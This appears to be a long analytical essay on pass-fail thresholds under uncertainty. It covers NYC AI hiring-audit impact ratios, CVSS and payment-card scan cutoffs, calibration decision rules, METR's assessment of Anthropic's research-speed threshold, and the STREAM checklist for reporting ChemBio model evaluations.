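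The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines too. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of federal equal employment agencies object that the Supreme Court has long treated disparate-impact claims as compatible with the rest of Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and the EEOC's rescission would not stop other agencies from using the guidelines. New York's audits can continue without the guidelines because the city's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio.

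### How little it takes to cross 0.8

Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the employer hires five men and four women. The impact ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the employer hires three women instead, it is 0.6. Neither result is good evidence about whether sex affected hiring, because even the second could easily happen by chance if sex made no difference (two-sided p = 0.65 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). With five men hired, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the employer hired no women.

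The city's own worked example has the same problem. It covers 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, and only one combination has a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also leave out their ratio because they make up less than 2% of the data, as long as the auditor explained why in the summary and still gave their number and selection rate.

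Comparing each group with the group that has the highest selection rate makes low ratios more likely, for the same reason that the best of 27 model versions tends to have an inflated score. If a tool selects half of all applicants at random from 14 groups of 50 people each, the highest selection rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of 0.61. With 1,000 people in each group, the ratio would be about 0.90. A low ratio in a small audit may therefore be due to chance, while a ratio of 0.9 in a very large audit may be a real difference that affects thousands of people. The department permits invented test data when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined that phrase, and the law has no decision rule for uncertainty.

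A ratio also does not show the size of the gap. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% differ by half a percentage point and give a ratio of 0.75, which is below the line, while rates of 60% and 48% differ by 12 points and give 0.8, which is not.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) found that 96% of the ratios in its smaller collection were above 0.8. The figures differ partly because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. A full audit can have 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations). If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one would do so in 61% of full audits.

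Many of the ratios are also uncertain because applicants often don't state their sex or race. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far each ratio could move. If x people are unknown, the selection rate for a group lies between these limits:

- lowest: selected ÷ (applied + x)
- highest: (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

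For example, suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio for women is 0.90. If there are 20 more applicants of unknown sex, the ratio could be as low as 0.75, which would happen if all 20 were women whom the tool rejected. Under this assumption, which the team accepts is extreme, 70% of the ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the team assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

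Auditors can also combine data from several employers and many kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The ratio is 0.5 for each job but 1 for the combined data, because the tool selects 75 of 200 applicants of each sex. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance appears to combine data this way, and recommends calculating ratios for each position, as existing employment standards do.

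Some companies nonetheless present the results as a pass. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A dashboard in another audit marked every result green, for "clear", although the audit used only test data. In one case, an auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit's ratios could not show how the tool treats real people.

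The same ratio appears in advice about AI outside New York. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, such as frameworks and scoring software, from governments and international organisations. More than 38% mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that Kaye and Dixon consider faulty. One was the four-fifths rule, applied outside the American employment law it was written for. The others were SHAP and LIME, two methods of explaining a model's output that can mislead. The count includes tools that only mention a measure, so it is better evidence of how these ideas spread than of how many organisations rely on them.

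### Who publishes, and who checks

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 (4.6%) with audit reports and 13 (3.3%) with the notices to applicants that the law also requires. These figures don't measure compliance, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool heavily enough for the law to apply. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

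The published audits may also be the favourable ones. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers thought a company's lawyers might consider a missing audit less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. If so, the 96% partly reflects selection and can't be used to estimate how hiring tools perform in general.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The potential violations concerned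 matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. They are possible breaches of the duty to audit and publish, and don't show that any tool discriminated.

Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that carries out hiring audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, citing limited resources. But applicants can seldom know that a tool has scored them unless the employer tells them, so a system based on complaints will probably miss employers who publish nothing.

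### How a software flaw gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates security flaws in software from 0 to 10. Its maintainer is FIRST, an international association of security teams. In version 3.1, published in 2019 and still common, an analyst chooses a category for each of several features, and each category has a fixed number:

| Feature | Categories and values |
|---|---|
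| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on a network 0.85; nearby network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; physically present 0.2 |
| Complexity of the attack (AC) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges needed | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| Help needed from a user | None 0.85; some 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A), each rated separately | None 0; low 0.22; high 0.56 |

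For a flaw that harms only the component it is in, the base score comes from three steps:

- exploitability = 8.22 × the product of the first four values
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10 (or 0 if there is no impact)

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all the data on a server, with no login and no help from a user, scores 7.5. That is the rounded sum of its exploitability, 3.89, and its impact, which is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. A flaw that lets the same attacker take the server offline also scores 7.5, because the formula gives the three kinds of loss equal weight. A hospital might fear the outage more, while a company that stores card numbers might be more worried about the exposed data.

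FIRST's user guide states that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the organisation would lose. A flaw gets the same base score on a payment server as on a disconnected test machine, whether criminals exploit it every day or nobody ever has. Analysts can add this information through optional inputs, but published scores usually leave it out.

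### How 4.0 became a failing mark

Companies that accept card payments must follow the security standard of the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council. If their systems are exposed to the internet, they generally need an approved company to scan those systems at least every three months. Under the council's guide for scanning companies, a system fails if it has any vulnerability with a CVSS base score of 4.0 or more, the bottom of FIRST's "medium" band. The business must then fix the problem and have the system scanned again, or successfully dispute the finding.

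The council made some exceptions that bring the rule closer to its purpose of protecting card data. A flaw that can only take a system offline does not cause a failure, whatever its score, while some flaws that expose data, such as those that let an attacker send commands to a database, cause a failure automatically. These exceptions would hardly be necessary if the score already measured the risk to card data.

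When a score is near the pass mark, a single judgement can decide the result. Suppose a flaw exposes a small amount of data to anyone on the internet. The system fails with a score of 5.3 if the analyst rates the attack's complexity as low, but passes with 3.7 if the analyst rates it as high. Complexity has no rating between low and high, so two careful analysts who disagree slightly about how hard the attack is can reach opposite results.

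A fixed pass mark still has advantages. Businesses choose and pay the companies that scan them, and those companies might be tempted to be lenient if they could decide which flaws matter. A public score from an outside source leaves less room for leniency and lets the council apply one rule to a corner shop and an airline.

### The argument over the arithmetic

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that people widely use CVSS severity scores as if they measured risk, and that FIRST had not justified the formula. The formula also assigns numbers to ordered categories, then multiplies and adds them. It uses 0.56 for a "high" loss and 0.22 for a "low" one, but nothing establishes that a high loss is about 2.5 times as bad.

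As with scores for refuse, partial and comply, the ranking can depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. The flaw that exposes all of a server's data scores 7.5, while one that causes low losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 7.3. If "low" were worth 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second would score 7.6 and rank above the first. It is hard to see what evidence could favour 0.22 over 0.25.

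FIRST partly answers this by explaining where the values came from. A group of experts sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced their judgements. On this view, the numbers encode expert opinion, and 0.22 need not measure anything. But outsiders would need to see the original judgements to check how well the formula fits them and how much the experts disagreed.

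The practical defence of CVSS is that a crude common score is better than none. Researchers report tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities a year, far more than any company can study individually, and before CVSS, software makers used their own scales, which customers couldn't compare. This is a good argument for using the score to decide which flaws to look at first, since ranking one slightly too high or low does little harm. It is a weaker argument for a failing mark, because the arithmetic isn't precise enough to justify passing a 3.9 and failing a 4.0. Any cutoff has this problem, but one on a scale closer to the risk of losing card data would at least put the borderline cases in a more sensible place.

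### Labels and probabilities

Version 4 of CVSS, which FIRST released in November 2023, makes scorers state which kinds of input they used:

| Label | What the score takes into account |
|---|---|
| CVSS-B | The flaw's own features only |
| CVSS-BT | Those features and the current threat, such as whether attack code exists |
| CVSS-BE | Those features and the organisation's own systems and needs |
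| CVSS-BTE | All three |

Someone who sees "CVSS-B 7.5" can tell that the score ignores both the threat and the organisation's circumstances. Version 4 also drops the old formula. Experts compared groups of similar combinations and ranked them by severity, and a flaw's score depends mainly on its group. This answers some objections to multiplying categories, though the ranking still depends on expert judgement. Anyone can still set a pass mark on a CVSS-B score, but the label makes clear what the pass mark leaves out. Hiring audits could similarly label ratios based on pooled data, invented data or data with a large share of unknown applicants.

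The other remedy is to estimate the missing quantity separately. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that gives each known vulnerability a probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. It updates the probabilities daily. FIRST compared two ways of choosing what to fix, using about 139,000 vulnerabilities and the attacks that its data partners saw in the 30 days after 1 October 2023:

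| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The last two columns are the sensitivity and positive predictive value of each rule. The EPSS rule takes about one twentieth of the work of the CVSS rule but misses 37% of the exploited flaws instead of 18%. Which is better depends on how many flaws a company can fix and how much harm a missed one would do. EPSS doesn't measure that harm, so it isn't a measure of risk either, and it leaves out attacks that nobody detects. A company that adopted 10% as a pass mark without considering its own systems would repeat the payment industry's mistake with a different number. One advantage of a probability over a severity score is that events can prove it wrong. If far more or far fewer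 than one in ten of the flaws rated at 10% are attacked, FIRST knows that its model needs correcting, whereas no event could show that a flaw rated 7.5 should have been rated 7.3.

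## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a limit: calibration laboratories and Anthropic's research-speed threshold

The payment card industry treats flaw scores as exact, passing a flaw that scores 3.9 and failing one that scores 4.0. Calibration laboratories often get readings this close to a limit, and an international standard requires them to decide beforehand how to account for uncertainty. Anthropic's safety policy includes a research-speed threshold, which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled, but the policy has no rule for cases where the true value could easily be on either side of the threshold.

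### How a laboratory decides that an instrument passes

A calibration laboratory compares an instrument with a more accurate reference and reports the error it finds. Many customers also want to know whether the instrument meets its specification. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory that answers this question must document a decision rule that sets out how measurement uncertainty affects the verdict. The customer must agree to the rule in advance, unless the specification already includes one. The laboratory must consider how often the rule will lead to wrong verdicts, and must identify in its report the rule, the specification and the results they apply to.

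ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, is a guide to choosing a rule. It relies on a 2012 document called JCGM 106 for the mathematics. For a specification with an upper limit, the main terms are:

- tolerance limit: the highest true value that the specification allows
- acceptance limit: the highest reading that the laboratory will pass
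- guard band: the tolerance limit minus the acceptance limit

Suppose the tolerance limit is 10 and the reading is 9.7, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.5. Expanded uncertainty is usually two standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.25. The limit is then (10 − 9.7) ÷ 0.25, or 1.2, standard deviations above the reading. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 12% chance that the true value exceeds 10.

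Simple acceptance uses no guard band, so the instrument passes. With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, the acceptance limit is 9.5 and the instrument does not pass. ILAC also lists a lenient rule, which rejects an instrument only if the reading exceeds the tolerance limit by more than the expanded uncertainty.

| Reading | Chance that the true value exceeds 10 | Simple acceptance | Guard band of 0.5 | Lenient rule |
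|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 9.7 | 12% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 10.3 | 88% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 10.6 | 99.2% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A narrower guard band, 0.83 times the expanded uncertainty, keeps the chance of wrongly passing an instrument below 5%, and a wider one, 1.5 times the expanded uncertainty, keeps it below 0.16%. A laboratory can also report four outcomes instead of two. A reading of 9.7 is then a "conditional pass", because it is below the limit but inside the guard band, and 10.3 is a "conditional fail". The electronics company Rohde & Schwarz uses these four outcomes in its own reports (*Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity*, 2021), while the testing company TÜV describes simple acceptance. Two careful laboratories could therefore give the same instrument different verdicts, so ILAC expects the customer and the laboratory to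 agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement.

Laboratories also call simple acceptance "shared risk", because a reading exactly on the limit is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. With a guard band, fewer faulty instruments pass but more good ones fail. ILAC holds that the customer carries the risk, since the customer chooses the rule. Failing a good instrument can also be expensive for the customer, who may have to investigate or even recall products made with it.

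An example in JCGM 106 instead gives the benefit of the doubt to a driver suspected of speeding. The police officer's reading has to be high enough to make it 99.9% certain that the driver broke the limit. In its definition of *guard band*, IUPAC, the international chemistry union, calls a stricter rule for passing an item "guarded acceptance" and a stricter rule for rejecting one "guarded rejection".

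The 12% in the example assumes that the laboratory knows nothing about the instrument except the reading. If past records show that true values for this type of instrument average 9.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, combining the records with the reading gives a best estimate of 9.56 and a 2.5% chance that the true value exceeds the limit. Customers with good records can choose a rule that limits the average risk across all their instruments, but ILAC warns that an individual instrument can pass under such a rule and still have almost a 50% chance of being outside its specification.

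### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second route has two conditions:

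- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research rather than, for example, more staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

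Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

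Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore not be enough. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that the increase needed today is perhaps tenfold. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the requirement further.

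Larger productivity figures are thus compatible with a doubling of progress. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) inferred from an eightfold rise in the amount of code each contributor merged that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

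### METR's estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic between August and October and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

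Much of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Source of the estimate | Current pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

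Brinsa explains that the interval in the first row covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

Including data on unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these data also make it harder to defend the view that there was one jump in capability and no lasting change in pace, which the public models alone could support. However, the tests are increasingly saturated, and faster progress on tasks that a program or a language model can grade may not extend to messier work.

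METR also tried to identify the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Multiplying this by about 1.15 for other factors gives the full doubling.

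Whether 1.7 is enough depends on how one reads the second condition. The policy requires the doubling to be "substantially" due to automation, which 80% would satisfy, but does not require AI alone to double the pace.

### A different baseline

METR compared the recent pace with a baseline, the pace over the 19 months to October 2025. Anthropic's threshold is based on the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI, which could be higher than METR's baseline. If that pace was 25% faster than the baseline, a pace of 1.9 times the baseline is about 1.5 times the fastest pace. Anthropic would then need to reach 2.5 times METR's baseline to meet the threshold.

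The correction could also go the other way. Researchers already used AI in 2025, and if it was helping significantly by then, part of METR's baseline includes the effect the threshold is meant to detect. Leaving out those months might give a slower baseline and a higher ratio.

The threshold also requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect, so an unusually slow period would not be a fair basis for comparison. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers makes this a concern. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.4 estimate is less relevant to Anthropic.

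Even summaries of the assessment use different baselines. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it, rather than with METR's 19 months. The difference may be small, but it can still change the result of a comparison with a threshold of exactly two.

### No rule for doubt

The estimate of 1.9 would be close to the line even if everyone accepted METR's baseline. Treating the 95% interval as a rough guide to the true figure gives between a 40% and a 56% chance that it exceeds 2, depending on the shape of the curve one fits to the interval. Three rules borrowed from calibration give these results:

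| Decision rule | Threshold counts as crossed if | Result for 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | The estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Benefit of the doubt to the public | Any of the interval is at least 2 | Crossed |
| Benefit of the doubt to Anthropic | The whole interval is at least 2 | Not crossed |

Anthropic's policy requires attribution of the doubling to AI to be "plausible", which is a fairly low standard of proof. It doesn't set a standard of proof for the doubling itself. The phrase "observes or expects" covers both measurements and forecasts, but leaves open how confident Anthropic has to be in either.

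In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording is defensible if the estimate is simply compared with the threshold, but readers can't tell from it how close the two were.

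Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. The August statement compares the pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's headline estimate compares it with the past. Both "less than double because of AI" and "about double overall" could therefore be true. But METR did not think the difference was only one of definition. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

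In a calibration laboratory, the customer who relies on the result chooses how much risk to accept. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If Anthropic wrongly decides that it hasn't crossed the threshold, the public bears much of the risk. If it wrongly decides that it has, the company bears most of the cost of precautions it didn't yet need. A rule could weigh these costs explicitly:

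act as if crossed when the probability exceeds cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 20%. At roughly even odds, it should act unless a false alarm would be at least about as bad as a miss. People will disagree about how bad each error is, but they could argue about that before the next estimate arrives, because choosing a rule after seeing the estimate amounts to choosing the verdict.

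### Whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. METR found that progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and the policy only requires that attribution to be plausible. Cotra's reading of METR's central estimate is reasonable, but it depends on METR's baseline being close to the policy's and on "about twice" counting as twice.

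Anthropic's wording is more cautious. Cotra quotes the company's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, as saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is weaker than saying that it expects to, and the difference matters because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. If Anthropic expected its pace to double within a few months, it could already have met the first condition without measuring a doubling.

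Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. So the two sides disagree more about how to classify the evidence than about the facts. The evidence supports "near the threshold, and possibly over it", which a calibration laboratory could report as a conditional result, but Anthropic's policy has no such category.

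### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR could also share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

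METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are missing.

Readers can therefore see that the AECI analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, with 1.9 from the main one, but they can't see why METR settled on about two rather than 1.4, or test its figure of 80% for AI's share. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

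Outsiders cannot check redacted data for faults like those METR (2026) found in an earlier review. In May, METR examined Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. It found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but readers could see which parts of the argument had failed.

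Disclosing the redactions does help. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have removed any part of the review, or vetoed it, but redacted nothing. A reader can therefore take that review as complete and the November assessment as a conclusion with much of its support missing. Without these statements, the two would look equally complete.

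The case for redaction is that full publication could speed up the process that worries METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes independent evaluators as a way around this problem, because they can see sensitive information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. But even a fully independent evaluator can be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. An accredited laboratory can keep a customer's data private because others have tested its methods, but METR was using new methods on a question that nobody had studied from inside a company in this way.

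An evaluator could publish the probability each team member gives that research is moving at more than twice the baseline pace, using first the evaluator's own baseline and then the one in Anthropic's policy. This would reveal few secrets. Readers would still have to trust the team, but they would know how close the decision was and how much it depended on the baseline.

Anthropic's policy contains a further check, but it is mandatory only if the company reaches the disputed verdict that its models have crossed the research threshold. If its own risk report covers such models and is significantly redacted, Anthropic must obtain a full external review, with almost nothing hidden from the reviewer, who must judge publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Without that verdict, Anthropic may still seek such a review, and a trust that helps oversee the company can request one.

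### When the quantity itself is in dispute

A guard band works when people agree on what they are measuring and can estimate how wrong the measurement might be. The kilogram has an agreed definition, and a laboratory can check its scale by weighing two objects separately and then together. "Progress in AI capabilities overall" has no agreed definition. AECI, like METR's time horizon, is one way of turning results on particular tasks into a number.

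Lewis's objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps applies here too. A developer whose score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next has doubled its pace if every point is worth the same, but has kept the same pace if points near the top are worth half as much. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. More benchmark results of the same kind would narrow the statistical interval but wouldn't show which assumption is right.

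A guard band based on the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would therefore not account for the larger problem. The threshold's example uses computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, while METR's main published figure uses benchmark scores, so the example doesn't settle the choice of scale either. The estimates of algorithmic progress that might connect the two are among the redacted evidence.

Anthropic defends some looseness in its thresholds on the grounds that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed one. It prefers to rely on detailed arguments. A fixed formula based on AECI could become useless as the benchmarks saturate. But Anthropic could leave the choice of evidence open and still name a baseline period, state how probable a doubling has to be, and decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed when reasonable scales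 give different results.

Anthropic would also need to decide what to do while the answer is unclear. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, even in ordinary testing. A laboratory can usually repeat the measurement, because the instrument will not have changed much by next week. If AI research is accelerating, the pace may have changed by the time a second assessment is ready, and the company will have trained new models.

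## What an evaluation report should contain: the STREAM checklist

METR told readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment, and roughly what kind. Most AI developers publish a model report (or "system card") describing how they tested a new model, but readers often can't tell what is missing from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what developers should disclose about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

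### How the checklist works

The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tried a late draft on two real model reports, to see whether they would score them consistently. The final version has 28 criteria in six groups:

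| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question |
| Test and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in place, and what testers did to get the model's best performance |
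| Results | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How people did on the test and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available before release, and any disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to some tests, so a report on a multiple-choice test, for example, doesn't need information about graders. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For uncertainty, a developer gets half a point for giving a confidence interval and the whole point for also giving the number of runs. The information has to be in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere.

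### Why a reader needs the details

Small changes to a test can alter what its results seem to show. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version with one correct answer per question. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so readers could conclude that it had not improved. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

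Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47% under standard conditions and 53% with better supporting software. It scores 64% when it also gets more computing time and testers count only the best of five answers to each question. The human experts in the example average 62%, so the model scores well below them or slightly above them depending on the elicitation. A report should also explain the 64%, because testers need the answer key to pick the best answer, and someone misusing the model would not have it.

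A low score can also mean that the model knew the answer and refused to give it. Developers should say which safeguards were on and how many questions the model refused, and ideally test the model with and without the safeguards. Surprisingly, a model in one OpenAI report scored higher on two of these tests with its safeguards than without them.

A comparison with people helps readers judge whether a score is worrying, but only if the people had a fair chance. Experts with too little time or no reason to try hard will do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to describe the experts' qualifications, time, tools and pay.

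Under the interpretation criteria, a report should explain how the results influenced the developer's decision. In another invented example, the developer decides before testing that a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, since multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. The developer should settle this interpretation in advance for the same reason it should agree on a decision rule before a measurement. The report should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results, because some companies have allowed only hours or days.

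The checklist includes a forecast because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. Developers should predict the effect of these improvements over the next three to six months. If they plan to publish the model's weights, they should also predict it over 12 to 24 months, because they can't take the weights back.

### What three developers disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. For its best-documented test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

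The three developers left out different things. On the virology test, which all three used in some form, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. A report that matched the best of the three on each criterion would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. Developers could fill some of the gaps in a sentence or two, for example by stating the number of questions in a published benchmark.

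None of the three met the other seven criteria. For instance, they gave no sample questions from these benchmarks and no full account of elicitation. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without a sample readers can't tell whether the questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan. No developer specified what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the thresholds combine into an overall judgement.

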